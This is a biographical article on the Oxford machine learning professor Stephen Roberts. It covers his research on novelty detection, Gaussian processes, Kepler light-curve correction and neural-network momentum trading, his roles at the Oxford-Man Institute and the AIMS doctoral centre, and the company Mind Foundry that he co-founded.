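# Stephen Roberts: Oxford machine learning professor and co-founder of Mind Foundry

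## Education, Imperial College and early research at Oxford, to 2014

Stephen Roberts is a British engineer and Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Machine Learning Research Group in the Department of Engineering Science. In machine learning, a computer fits a model to data and uses it to make predictions or decisions. Roberts is also a professorial fellow of Somerville College and co-founder and scientific adviser of the company Mind Foundry. He is a director of the Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Stephen Roberts* page.

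### Degrees and posts

Published biographies of Roberts disagree about his education. His first degree was in physics, probably from Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Stephen Roberts* profile gives the subject but not the university. Alpha Events' *Stephen Roberts*, a biography for a 2025 investment conference, places the degree at Oxford, but it is weak evidence by itself because it also describes him as director of the Oxford-Man Institute, Oxford's research institute for quantitative finance, four years after he left that job. The list of fellows in Somerville College's 2023–24 report is better evidence. The college puts degrees from other universities in brackets after a fellow's name, and Roberts is listed only as "MA, DPhil", with none in brackets.

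Roberts's department credits him with a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in machine learning, while some online biographies add a PhD in signal processing from Imperial College London. The extra degree probably comes from a misreading. According to *Professor Stephen Roberts*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he "completed a PhD in Signal Processing and was appointed to the faculty at Imperial". This places his job at Imperial but does not identify the university that awarded the PhD. The two subjects could also describe the same degree. In *EEG analysis using self-organisation*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1991) used a neural network to sort recordings of the brain's electrical activity during sleep, which involves both machine learning and signal processing, and the paper carries an Oxford affiliation. No public thesis record has been found to confirm the title or year,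 but a single Oxford doctorate fits all the first-hand evidence.

Roberts then joined the faculty at Imperial. Online biographies date this to 1994, but neither his department nor CSaP confirms the year. Both say he took up his Oxford post in 1999. The Society of Oxford University Engineers (SOUE) listed him as a Reader, the rank below professor, in a report from shortly before spring 2003. SOUE News reported that he gained the title of Professor in the university's 2003–4 Recognition of Distinction Exercise. This supports the usual date of 2004 for his professorship, although the notice does not give a subject for the title. He certainly became a fellow of Somerville, but the starting year is uncertain.

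### Spotting unfamiliar data

Roberts's early papers with Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, dealt with medical signals about which little was known in advance. Their sleep study used a self-organising map, a network that places similar inputs close together, to find clusters of brain activity without the predefined rules of conventional sleep scoring. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) addressed the different problem of deciding whether an input is unlike the data used to train the model.

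An ordinary classifier needs examples of every class it has to recognise, but a long epilepsy recording may contain hours of normal activity and very few seizures. Roberts and Tarassenko modelled only the normal states. They used a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters that together cover the region where normal data fall, and the model grew during training. In a network of this type, the program adds a new cluster when a training example lies too far from every existing one. It then uses the same distance threshold to screen new inputs, flagging any that lie beyond it as novel.

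If normal readings cluster around 10 and around 20, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is three standard deviations, a reading of 15 is novel even though it may be the exact average of the training data. A cruder rule based on distance from the average would classify it as normal.

Reusing the training threshold spares the engineer one arbitrary choice, and the stated aim of the work was to reduce such choices. The method was demonstrated on a single sample problem, detecting epileptic seizures within a data record. This is enough to show that the idea works, but not to establish clinical accuracy. Flagged data also don't necessarily indicate a seizure, because a loose electrode can produce novel data too.

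### Bayesian inference and the need for error bars

A novelty flag gives a yes or a no. Much of Roberts's later work attaches a degree of confidence to every prediction, and the tool for this is Bayesian inference: updating a probability distribution over possible explanations as data arrive. With θ for an explanation and d for the data, the rule is

p(θ | d) = p(d | θ) p(θ) / p(d)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability of the explanation before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(d | θ), is the probability of the data if the explanation is true. Dividing by p(d) makes the updated probabilities add up to one.

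Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of being faulty, and that faulty sensors give odd readings 90% of the time while working sensors give them 5% of the time. After one odd reading, the probability of a fault is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. After a second, independent odd reading, it is about 77%. The first odd reading is a good reason to check the sensor again but a poor reason to replace it, and a report of only "faulty" or "working" would lose that distinction.

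Forecasts have the same problem. Roberts, Osborne and colleagues illustrated it with three data points, at x = 0, 1 and 2, in *Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference*, the March 2012 draft of a paper that came out the next year as *Gaussian Processes for Time-Series Modelling*. They drew a smooth curve through the points, then a family of curves that fitted almost equally well but went in very different directions beyond x = 2. Reporting only the best-fitting curve hides that disagreement, which is greatest where a forecaster needs help. If a ship needs 3.5 metres of water, a forecast of 4 metres give or take 10 centimetres supports a different decision from 4 metres give or take a metre.

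Roberts also presented this argument to a Royal Society audience in 2012. The lecture slides, *(Sequential) Non-parametric Bayesian inference for Time Series Modelling* (Roberts, Osborne and colleagues, 2012), describe the talk as a conceptual overview without "endless equations".

### Gaussian processes, with a worked example

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. Roberts and colleagues explained it by starting with two quantities that tend to rise and fall together, so that measuring one narrows the plausible range of the other. They then extended the idea to the values of an unknown curve at any number of times. A measurement at noon narrows the plausible range at half past twelve considerably but hardly affects the range at midnight.

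The covariance function, or kernel, sets how quickly that connection fades. A common choice is the squared exponential:

k(t, t′) = h² exp(−((t − t′) / λ)²)

Here h sets the typical size of the curve's variations, and λ sets the time over which they happen. Many textbooks put an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, but the numbers below follow the draft, which omits it.

Suppose there are n readings, with values y at times t₁ to tₙ, and the aim is to predict the curve at a new time s. Let K be the n-by-n table of covariances between the reading times, c the column of covariances between s and each reading time, and μ the mean expected before any data. The prediction has

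mean: m = μ(s) + cᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

variance: v = k(s, s) − cᵀ K⁻¹ c

The mean starts from the prior expectation and shifts towards the readings, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The variance starts from its prior value and falls by an amount that depends on how close the readings are. Noisy readings add a noise variance σ² to the diagonal of K.

Suppose the curve is a temperature's departure from its long-run average, with μ = 0, h = 1 degree and λ = 1 hour. A noiseless thermometer reads 1 degree above average at noon. What is the departure at 12:30?

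With one reading, K is 1 and c is exp(−0.25) = 0.78. The predicted mean is 0.78 × 1 = 0.78 degrees. The variance is 1 − 0.78² = 0.39, so the standard deviation is 0.63. For two o'clock, c drops to exp(−4) = 0.02, so the noon reading barely affects the forecast. The mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is back to almost exactly 1.

A second reading, at one o'clock, is 0.5 degrees above average. The covariance between the two reading times is exp(−1) = 0.37, and 12:30 has covariance 0.78 with each of them. By symmetry each reading gets the weight 0.78 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.57. The mean at 12:30 becomes 0.57 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.85 degrees. The variance becomes 1 − 2 × 0.78 × 0.57 = 0.11, which gives a standard deviation of 0.34, nearly half what it was with one reading. The mean is a little above the midpoint of the two readings, 0.75, because under this model the curve tends to return to zero on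 either side and therefore to bulge in between.

Noise in a reading reduces its influence on the prediction. If the noon reading were the only one and had a noise variance of 0.25, K would be 1.25, the mean at 12:30 would fall to 0.62, and the standard deviation would rise to 0.72.

The variance formula does not include the readings y, so once h, λ and the noise level are fixed, an engineer can calculate how much a measurement would reduce the uncertainty before taking it. Roberts and colleagues applied this to four tide gauges off the south coast of England. In a simulation, their program took a new reading only when necessary to keep the uncertainty in tide height below 10 centimetres. It took 358 readings with a separate model for each gauge, and 119 with a joint model that had learned that the gauges moved together and that two lagged the others by about ten minutes.

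The joint model also predicted better. Its typical error on tide data was 3.8 centimetres, against 8.7 for separate Gaussian processes, 17 for a Kalman filter (a standard forecasting method) and 75 for repeating the last reading. Much of the gain came during gaps in the data. When one gauge dropped out, its separate model predicted the usual tide, while the joint model used an unexpectedly low reading at another gauge, caused by a strong northerly wind, and predicted a low tide at both. The comparison was fair to the Kalman filter, which the team had given the history length that suited it best, but it covered only five days on one stretch of coast.

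A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates depend on its assumptions, which can be wrong. Far from any data, its predictions return to the prior mean, and a model with a periodic kernel will extend a cycle into the future with high confidence whether or not the cycle lasts. The values of h and λ are also uncertain. Picking the single best-fitting pair ignores this uncertainty, so Roberts and colleagues preferred to average over many plausible values, although these averages have no exact formula and must be approximated. The computation needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the data requires about eight times as much computation.

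Some of these failures can be fixed within the method. Roberts and colleagues described kernels that allow a series to change character suddenly and treat the date of the change as another unknown to infer. They applied one to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from July 1972 to June 1975. The model found clear breaks in the data, which the researchers thought probably matched the start of the OPEC oil embargo in October 1973 and Richard Nixon's resignation in August 1974.

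### Correcting the Kepler telescope's data

Kepler, a NASA space telescope launched in March 2009, recorded the brightness of about 150,000 stars to find planets. A planet that crosses in front of its star causes small, regular dips in the star's light curve, the record of its brightness over time. The instrument also introduced errors, called systematics, that appeared in many light curves at once, such as slow drifts and the effects of heaters switching on and off. These errors are hard to remove without also removing the stars' natural flickering, which Kepler was precise enough to detect in many stars.

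Roberts, McQuillan and colleagues (2013), in *Astrophysically robust systematics removal using variational inference*, a collaboration between Oxford's engineers and astrophysicists, approached this with Bayesian inference but without a Gaussian process. They used a linear model, in which each light curve is the star's true signal plus some amount of each shared trend plus noise. To fit it they used variational inference, which replaces an intractable probability distribution with a simpler one close to it and so runs quickly on large datasets. The method works in a loop:

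1. For each star, the program predicts the light curve as a weighted sum of the other light curves. Every weight has a prior centred on zero and stays near zero unless the data support something larger.
2. It measures how evenly each prediction draws on the other stars, using the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a star's share of the squared weights. Among 200 stars, equal weights on the other 199 give about 7.6 bits, and one dominant star gives close to zero.
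3. It takes the ten predictions with the highest entropy and extracts the main shape they share.
4. If that shape explains less than 80% of the variation among the ten, the program stops.
5. Otherwise it smooths the shape to remove noise, subtracts the right amount of it from every light curve and returns to the first step.

The method relies on entropy to distinguish instrument errors, which affect most stars a little, from strong stellar signals, which belong to one star or a few. Older methods picked out whatever explained the most variation overall, so a few very variable stars could skew their results.

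The team first tried the method on 200 artificial light curves to which they had added two false trends. The trends cut the median correlation with the original curves to 0.11, and the correction raised it to 0.98. They then corrected 33.5 days of real data from May and June 2009, with 1,639 observations of each of 156,097 stars. They inferred a separate set of trends for each of the detector's 84 output channels.

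For most stars, the results were similar to those of NASA's software. But in the two channels that the team compared in detail, the new method left less scatter in most light curves, on timescales of 30 minutes, six hours and six days. For fainter stars, the scatter often differed by a factor of three or more. NASA's correction also added rapid noise that was not in the raw data.

A method that erased real stellar signals would also reduce scatter, so Roberts and colleagues added known wave-like signals to the raw data of 200 quiet stars, ran the correction and checked how well the signals survived. The discrepancy averaged 1% of the signal's variance and never exceeded 5%. This is good evidence that the correction preserves smooth, regular variation, but the test covered only one detector channel and is weaker evidence for abrupt changes such as flares.

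The smoothing step also could not handle sudden jumps caused by the instrument, and it missed a periodic error that arose because one of the telescope's guide stars was a pair of stars eclipsing each other. The linear model assumes that a trend affects a given star by the same amount throughout, so it fails if that amount drifts. The team set the 80% threshold by trial and error. One month of data was a small part of the more than three years that the mission had released by then. The telescope also turned by 90 degrees every quarter, which moved each star to a different detector.

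The team published the corrected light curves for other astronomers to use. *K2SC* (2016) was the first paper in this line of work to use Gaussian processes, applying them to data from K2, the telescope's second mission. *Robust, open-source removal of systematics in Kepler data* (2017) returned to the original mission and cited the 2013 method.

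## Finance, doctoral training and engineering honours, 2014 to 2021

At Oxford in these years, Roberts ran a doctoral training centre for autonomous systems and the Oxford-Man Institute of Quantitative Finance. Quantitative finance uses mathematics and data to price investments, measure risk and decide what to trade. Prices are noisy measurements that arrive one after another, much like the tide readings and light curves Roberts had already worked on.

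### The Oxford-Man Institute

Oxford and the investment firm Man Group launched the institute in 2007. Man initially committed £13.75 million, according to Hedgeweek's *University of Oxford and Man Group launch Institute for Quantitative Finance*. Of this, £10.45 million was to run the institute for five years and £3.3 million was to endow a professorship. Man alone provided the core funding, and it put its research laboratory in the same building to bring its staff closer to the academics. The institute began with about 20 members, half of them senior academics from elsewhere in the university. They planned to study topics ranging from why some hedge funds outperform others to the statistics of fast-moving financial data.

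Roberts was director of the Oxford-Man Institute from 2015 to 2021, according to his University of Oxford profile and the Oxford Martin School. Some online biographies give 2014 as the start, but the Oxford pages are better evidence. He succeeded the mathematician Terry Lyons and was followed by Álvaro Cartea, a professor of mathematical finance, whose appointment is covered in the University of Oxford's *New Director Appointed at the Oxford-Man Institute*.

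The main change under Roberts was a turn towards machine learning. In May 2016 the institute announced that it would join the Department of Engineering Science and work alongside the department's machine learning researchers. Leaper (2016) reported in the trade outlet HedgeNordic on plans for two senior research fellows in machine learning for finance. The institute would also benefit from the machine learning groups' public research grants, while Man AHL, Man Group's quantitative investment business, remained its core commercial funder. Soon afterwards Mihaela van der Schaar, an electrical engineer whose research included machine learning, took up the endowed professorship (Hedgeweek, *Mihaela van der Schaar named Man Professorship Quantitative Finance*).

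When Roberts stepped down, the University of Oxford said he had "pioneered" this transition. The changes of 2016 support the claim, though farewell announcements tend to be generous. In 2026 the Oxford-Man Institute still describes its work as strongly focused on machine learning. Oxford Mathematics (2022) announced an extension of the institute's funding until at least 2027.

### A neural network that follows trends

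One study from Roberts's time as director shows what machine learning could add to momentum trading, an established method of betting that a recent price trend will continue. Momentum traders have to decide how to measure the trend and how much to stake on it. They can trade futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something, such as wheat or a government bond, at a fixed price on a later date. They "go long" when they expect the price to rise and "go short" when they expect it to fall.

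In *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019) used a neural network both to estimate price trends and to set position sizes. They called the result a Deep Momentum Network and believed it was the first use of deep learning for time series momentum trading.

Most earlier studies had trained a network to forecast the next price movement and then added a separate trading rule. But a strategy can lose money even when most of its forecasts are right. One that gains 0.1% on nine days out of ten and loses 2% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses an average of 0.11% a day. Lim and colleagues therefore trained the network on a measure of trading performance, the Sharpe ratio.

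The Sharpe ratio is return per unit of risk. The usual definition takes the average return in excess of a safe investment's and divides it by the standard deviation of returns, also called volatility. Lim and colleagues left out the safe investment and used

Sharpe ratio = √252 × mean(R) / sd(R)

where R stands for daily returns and 252 is the number of trading days in a year. The square root converts a daily ratio to an annual one, because over many days the average return grows in proportion to time but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A strategy that earns 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6.

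Training worked as follows:

1. For each contract and day, the network read recent price trends and produced a position X between −1 (fully short) and 1 (fully long).
2. The program multiplied X by 15% and divided by the contract's recent annual volatility σ, so that volatile contracts got smaller positions.
3. It multiplied the result by the contract's return the next day, r, to get the return that the position would have earned: R = X × (15% / σ) × r.
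4. It calculated the Sharpe ratio of these returns across many contracts and days, and put a minus sign in front to turn it into a loss, a number that training tries to make small.
5. It worked out how a slight change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, adjusted the weights to reduce it, and repeated the process.

Suppose a contract has a volatility of 30%, the network outputs X = 0.5, and the price rises by 2% the next day. The position earns 0.5 × 0.5 × 2%, or 0.5%. Training the network doesn't require a dataset of correct positions, and none exists.

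The training score treats each contract's return on each day separately, so it ignores the tendency of some contracts to rise and fall together, which affects the risk of the whole portfolio. Unlike a Gaussian process, the network also provides no estimate of its predictions' uncertainty. The method accounts for risk only through the Sharpe ratio and the volatility scaling.

### How well the network traded

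Lim and colleagues tested the method on historical prices for 88 futures contracts, including commodities, bonds and currencies, from 1990 to 2015. Every five years they retrained each model from scratch on all the data up to that point, then fixed its weights and tested it on the next five years. The results therefore cover 1995 to 2015, and each model was tested only on prices outside its training data.

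They compared the networks with three simple strategies. The first was always long. The second went fully long if a contract had risen over the past year and fully short if it had fallen. The third, known as MACD, compared short-term and long-term moving averages and cut its position when a trend became extreme.

Lim and colleagues tested four types of model, from a linear formula to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a summary of the past from one day to the next and learns what to keep in it. They trained a separate version of each on the Sharpe ratio, on average return, on the size of the next price movement and on its direction. The LSTM trained on the Sharpe ratio did best. The table gives results after they scaled every portfolio to a volatility of about 15% a year. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so a cost of 10 basis points is £1 for every £1,000 traded.

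| Strategy | Annual return, no costs | Sharpe ratio, no costs | Sharpe ratio, costs of 10 basis points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always long | 11.7% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Direction of past year | 21.5% | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| MACD | 17.2% | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| LSTM trained on Sharpe ratio | 45.1% | 2.91 | −5.31 |
| Same LSTM, trained with costs included | – | – | 0.91 |

The LSTM earned the 45% return only after its positions were multiplied by nearly ten to match the volatility of the other strategies. Before the scaling, it earned 4.5% a year, less than the 5.4% from following the past year's direction. Its advantage was steadier returns, with volatility of only 1.6% against 4.6%.

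The training target mattered a great deal. The same type of LSTM reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 when trained on average return, 0.79 when trained to forecast the size of price movements and 0.49 when trained to forecast their direction. After scaling, Sharpe training also gave the best results within each of the other three model types. More complex networks did not always do better. WaveNet, a design that combines weekly, monthly and quarterly patterns, reached only 0.96 even with Sharpe training, well below the simple rule based on the past year.

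Picking the best of sixteen combinations after a test makes the winner look better than it is, but this probably explains only a small part of the LSTM's lead. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 0.9 higher than the next-best model's, and the standard error of such a ratio is about 0.2 for twenty years of roughly independent daily returns.

Trading costs are a much bigger problem. The machine learning models traded about ten times as much as the always-long strategy and earned little on each trade. The LSTM kept its lead only while costs stayed below about 2 to 3 basis points, which limits it to contracts that are cheap to trade. At 10 basis points its average return was −83% a year, and it made money on only 34% of days.

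To remedy this, Lim and colleagues subtracted the cost of each change in position from the returns used in training, so that the network learned to trade only when the expected gain justified the cost. At the high trading cost of 10 basis points, this restored the LSTM's performance, but only to slightly above that of the past-year rule, at 0.91 against 0.86.

Lim and colleagues published the study in *The Journal of Financial Data Science* in autumn 2019 and named changes in market behaviour over time as a problem for future work. *Few-Shot Learning Patterns in Financial Time-Series for Trend-Following Strategies* (2023) built on the study, describing direct training on the Sharpe ratio as the method's main innovation and the LSTM as its primary component. The 2023 paper also states that Deep Momentum Networks beat standard momentum strategies for a given level of risk, but it cites the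 2019 study for this and so does not independently confirm it.

### The doctoral training centre

Roberts also became director of Oxford's centre for doctoral training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), before his work at the Oxford-Man Institute began. The centre is a publicly funded programme that trains yearly groups of doctoral students to work on machines, such as driverless cars, that sense their surroundings and act without constant human control. Roberts oversaw Oxford's application for the centre. He was already director when the government confirmed the funding in 2014, according to Somerville College's *Somerville professor wins government funding for new Oxford doctoral training centre*. It was one of 19 centres funded in that round, which together were to train 900 students.

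The centre joined two departments, Engineering Science and Computer Science. According to AIMS CDT, its reasoning is that research concentrates too much on new algorithms and that too few people can build them into complete systems. A driverless car, for example, needs software that recognises pedestrians, reliable sensors, a controller that brakes in time and a way of checking that the controller will not fail. Students therefore learn four subjects: machine learning, robotics and vision, networks of connected devices, and control and verification. Verification uses mathematical methods to show that a system meets its requirements.

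The groups were small. An undated advertisement, the Technical University of Crete's *Up to 9 Fully Funded Studentships in the CDT*, offered four years of funding with a stipend of at least £13,863 a year. By 2020 the centre had more than 200 applications for about a dozen places, according to AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2019/20*. Students began with classes and practical sessions, programming methods such as Gaussian processes and working on a simulated rescue mission with real robots. They then did two short projects in different laboratories, which let them try out a supervisor before committing to a doctoral topic and three years of research.

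The Oxford Martin School dates Roberts's time as founding director from 2015 to 2020. The start date is probably too late, since he had the job in 2014 and a former student quoted by AIMS CDT recalls starting the course that year. The end date is more plausible because Michael Osborne, who had worked with Roberts on Gaussian processes, signed the 2019/20 review as director. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the centre's public funder, later paid for a new phase under the same name. Its lead investigator was Niki Trigoni, according to the University of Oxford's *New Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS)*.

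### The Man Group research chair

Man Group also helped to pay for Roberts's own post, the Royal Academy of Engineering/Man Group Research Chair in Machine Learning, a five-year professorship that the academy supported as well. The Hedge Fund Journal's undated announcement describes him as already leading the Oxford-Man Institute, so it cannot be earlier than 2015. He had the title by October 2018, when the Oxford Podcasts episode *Is the banking sector about to change for ever?* used it to introduce him as a guest. The hour-long episode, hosted by the philosopher Peter Millican, discussed what AI would mean for bank workers and for the role of finance in society.

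The chair's aim was to combine many sources of data as they arrive and produce predictions fast enough to be useful. There is usually a trade-off between speed and precision, because more careful calculations take longer. Roberts wanted to bring existing models together in a single system that reduced this trade-off and worked in many fields, including finance. He linked the project to the main theme of his earlier research. "Challenging engineering problems are rarely black and white", he said, so the key was to find ways to manage uncertainty and adapt to changing conditions.

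Sandy Rattray, then chief executive of Man Group's Man AHL, said the firm applied techniques from the Oxford-Man Institute in its clients' trading programmes and expected Roberts's research to help it "deliver value" to them. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *New industry academia partnerships announced to address major engineering challenges* lists research that meets the industrial partner's needs among the duties of its research chairs. The chairs are also expected to win enough outside grants for their groups to support themselves by the end of the five years.

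Man therefore funded Roberts's research through both the institute and the chair. In the momentum study, Lim and colleagues acknowledge the institute's funding and thank Anthony Ledford, Man AHL's chief scientist, for comments. These ties are a reason to read the results with some care, although the paper includes the trading-cost figures that make its best model look bad. Man has not said publicly whether it ever traded with a Deep Momentum Network.

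### Fellowships

The Royal Academy of Engineering elected Roberts a fellow, probably in 2015. Somerville College announced the election without giving the year, but mentioned that HumBug, a project to detect mosquitoes by sound, had won the Google Impact Challenge the year before. Google held that competition in Britain in 2014.

Election is a substantial honour. Oxford Sparks' *Three Oxford academics elected as Royal Academy of Engineering Fellows* (2025) puts the fellowship at around 1,700 people and lists exceptional contributions to a field among the grounds for joining. The academy recognised Roberts's methods for automated reasoning and decision-making in complex, noisy and uncertain engineering problems. In its announcement, Somerville singled out his Bayesian models for independent component analysis, a technique that separates mixed signals, such as two voices picked up by two microphones.

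His other fellowships differ in how much they say about his research. The Oxford Martin School lists three, without dates:

- The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, awards fellowship as its senior grade of membership, for sustained professional achievement.
- ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a research network that selects its fellows for their work in machine learning. Roberts is also co-director of its Oxford unit, according to his University of Oxford profile.
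- The Royal Statistical Society opens its fellowship to anyone with an interest in statistics, so this one is a membership more than an award.

The Alpha Events conference biography also lists Roberts as a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but neither Oxford profile does. The institute has appointed university academics as fellows for fixed terms, so he may have held a fellowship that has since ended. The biography is not enough to confirm this, because its job title for him is out of date.

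## Mind Foundry and the use of machine learning in business, 2015 to 2026

Mind Foundry is a spin-out, a company formed to commercialise university research. Roberts founded it with Maike Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who previously published as Michael Osborne. The company first sold general software to businesses, then specialised in insurance, infrastructure and defence. By 2026 it presented itself as a defence and national security company.

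### Founding

Endole's *Mind Foundry Limited* dates the company to 20 November 2015, and Companies House's *Stephen John ROBERTS* lists Roberts as a director from 9 December that year. Many accounts date the company to 2016 instead, the year Oxford announced the spin-out.

Roberts had been in business before Mind Foundry. Companies House lists him as a director of Infersoft (from 2008), Farmware (from 2010) and Infodyn (from 2011), and as a member of the partnership Celeritas Markets from 2008 to 2011. All four are now dissolved.

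Mind Foundry started with £1.2 million from private investors, a university fund and the investment company Oxford Sciences Innovation, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights* (2016). Its first chief executive, David Pool, came from the data analytics industry. BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and the energy company Santos had already used techniques from the founders' research group. Roberts said that data were growing faster than the computing power needed to process them, and that more data did not necessarily bring more insight.

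### Bayesian optimisation

One of the company's first products helped customers choose settings, such as how much of each raw material a factory should use or which parameters an investment firm should set for a trading strategy. Often the only way to judge a combination is to try it, which can be slow or expensive. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations.

The product, OPTaaS (short for "Optimization as a Service"), used Bayesian optimisation to find a good combination in far fewer trials. Its product manager, Brecque (2018), in *The Intuitions Behind Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, explained the method, which works in a loop:

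1. The customer lists the settings and the allowed values of each, and the program recommends a few varied combinations to start with.
2. The customer tries them and sends back a score for each, such as a model's accuracy or a strategy's Sharpe ratio.
3. The program fits a Gaussian process to the scores, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried combination.
4. It calculates the expected gain from trying each one and recommends the combination with the highest.
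5. The customer tries that combination and sends back the score, and the program returns to step 3.

A common measure of expected gain is the expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f\*, 0)]

Here f(x) is the unknown score of combination x, f\* is the best score so far, and E means the average over everything the model considers possible. A score below f\* counts as zero, not as a loss, because the customer can go back to the best combination already found. If the model predicts a mean m with standard deviation s, the formula becomes

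EI = (m − f\*) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (m − f\*) / s

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 80%. The model predicts 81% for combination A, give or take 1 point, and 78% for combination B, give or take 6. The expected improvement is 1.1 points for A and 1.5 for B. The program therefore recommends B, even though B will probably score below 80%, because it has a reasonable chance of scoring much higher. If B's uncertainty were only 2 points, its expected improvement would fall to 0.2 and the program would choose A.

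OPTaaS received only the settings and scores, so customers could keep their data and models private. It also chose automatically among several models and several measures of expected gain. But the scores can't show that no better combination exists, and a badly chosen kernel can misdirect the search.

The method came from research Roberts had helped do. In *Gaussian processes for global optimization* (2009), Osborne, Garnett and Roberts treated the search for the best input as a series of decisions. With large datasets, however, even one trial could take a long time. In *Automated Machine Learning on Big Data using Stochastic Algorithm Tuning* (2014), Nickson, Osborne and colleagues, including Roberts, ran many thousands of quick trials on samples of the data. Each score was less reliable, and there were too many for an ordinary Gaussian process, so they used a sparse approximation. They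 reported a substantial improvement over existing methods on a forecasting task with real data.

The company's own demonstration is weaker evidence. Mind Foundry's *Visualising Black Box Optimisation Problems in Machine Learning* applied the product to a standard test function with two settings. After five trials the model looked little like the true function, but after 35 it was much closer. This illustrates how the method learns, but the demonstration did not compare it with a simpler approach, such as picking combinations at random.

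### Software for people who are not data scientists

In June 2019 Mind Foundry launched a broader product that guided business users through building a machine learning model from their own data. The company said that this would take minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and that anyone could do it, whatever their technical ability, according to *Mind Foundry launches machine learning platform that quickly transforms business problem owners* (2019) by Parkwalk Advisors, which was an investor in the company.

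Roberts, then chief scientific advisor, said that Mind Foundry aimed to create 1,000 "citizen data scientists" by 2020 and to keep humans "in the loop". It is unclear whether the company met the target. A promotional feature in Raconteur called the product a world leader but mentioned that the company had only recently attracted its first subscribers.

Making models easier to build does not make it easier to tell whether they work. Someone building a model to predict which customers will leave, for example, may accidentally include data recorded after those customers left. The model will then do very well in testing and fail in use. Software can catch some of these mistakes, but users still need to know where their data came from.

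### The move into insurance

Mind Foundry raised $13.6 million in November 2020, bringing its total funding to $24.4 million, according to its announcement that year. The lead investor was Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance, a Japanese insurer whose British subsidiary had already tried the software. Mind Foundry's lawyers, Penningtons Manches Cooper, gave matching figures of over £10 million and more than £18 million in *Corporate team advises AI spin out on Series A investment*. The press reported a further round of $22 million in October 2023.

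Aioi and Mind Foundry also set up a joint research laboratory in Oxford in November 2022. The University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* (2023) described it as continuing earlier work on safe driving and automation. The laboratory's projects included algorithms to detect signs of cognitive decline in Japanese drivers and a product to help local governments inspect bridges.

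In December 2025 the laboratory agreed to buy Mind Foundry's AI consulting division, including its contracts and intellectual property, according to Insurance Edge's *Aioi Nissay Dowa Buys Consulting Division From Mind Foundry* (2025). Roberts and Osborne joined other academics on the laboratory's advisory board. Roberts said its work went beyond insurance to risk, the environment and "the impact AI will have on us all".

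### Detecting insurance fraud

The best-documented use of Mind Foundry's technology is a system that helps Aioi's British business find fraudulent claims. The main account is Mind Foundry's *Using Continuous Metalearning to govern AI models used for fraud detection in insurance*, which the British government published in a collection of case studies without endorsing them.

The system picks out suspicious claims for staff to review and, if necessary, investigate. Fraudsters change their methods, so a model that worked well at first can get worse. The software therefore checks for drift, a change in the pattern of incoming data. It can also learn a new type of fraud from a few confirmed examples, where older methods might need hundreds or thousands. Staff can see which features of the claims influenced the model most. The software also records each version of the model and the data behind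 it, so that an auditor can trace what changed.

The company acknowledged that the method worked only for models that process claims in batches, such as hourly or daily ones. Investigators mostly look into claims that already seem suspicious, so any fraud model trained on their findings may never learn about frauds that nobody suspected.

Insurance Edge reported that Aioi credits the laboratory with a 2% cut in its British business's claims costs, a 120% improvement in fraud detection and a 500% increase in the automated fraud referrals it retained. The figures have no baselines, so a 500% increase could mean a rise from 10 to 60 or from 1,000 to 6,000. They also don't show how many honest customers came under suspicion. Aioi was not an independent judge, because it was a customer, the lead investor and a partner in the laboratory. But its decision to buy the consulting business suggests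 it found the work useful.

### Defence work and Roberts's present role

An earlier version of Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* page listed separate heads for insurance, infrastructure and defence. By August 2026, the company's home page, *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, presented only defence and security work. The sale of the consulting division probably explains much of the change.

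The company now promotes two products. SENTRY combines data from several sensors into one picture of what is happening in an area. NIGHTINGALE helps sonar operators find submarines by analysing tones in underwater sound and ranking possible threats. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, reports that NIGHTINGALE works with systems made by the defence company Thales, and that the OPTaaS service is no longer reachable. BAE Systems is also collaborating with Mind Foundry, according to the trade outlet GovConExec. These partnerships show that defence companies are interested, but there are no public test results for either product.

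Sources give different current titles for Roberts. In May 2026 Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* page listed him as "Co-founder and Chief Science Officer", a title he shared with Osborne. The chief executive was Lindsay Chadwick, previously the company's general counsel. In December 2026 his University of Oxford profile listed him as "Co-Founder and Scientific Advisor". His title may have changed in between, or the two pages may describe the same part-time role. He is certainly still a professor and a co-founder, and "Scientific Advisor" is the safer title to use because the Oxford page is more recent.

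### Explanation and human judgement

In *Explaining AI Explainability*, an undated Mind Foundry interview, Roberts described an "AI triangle" of the model, the data and the inference, and said that a working system needs all three. Transparency has to cover all three as well. If a bank publishes its lending model but not the training data, for example, customers can't tell whether the data left out people like them.

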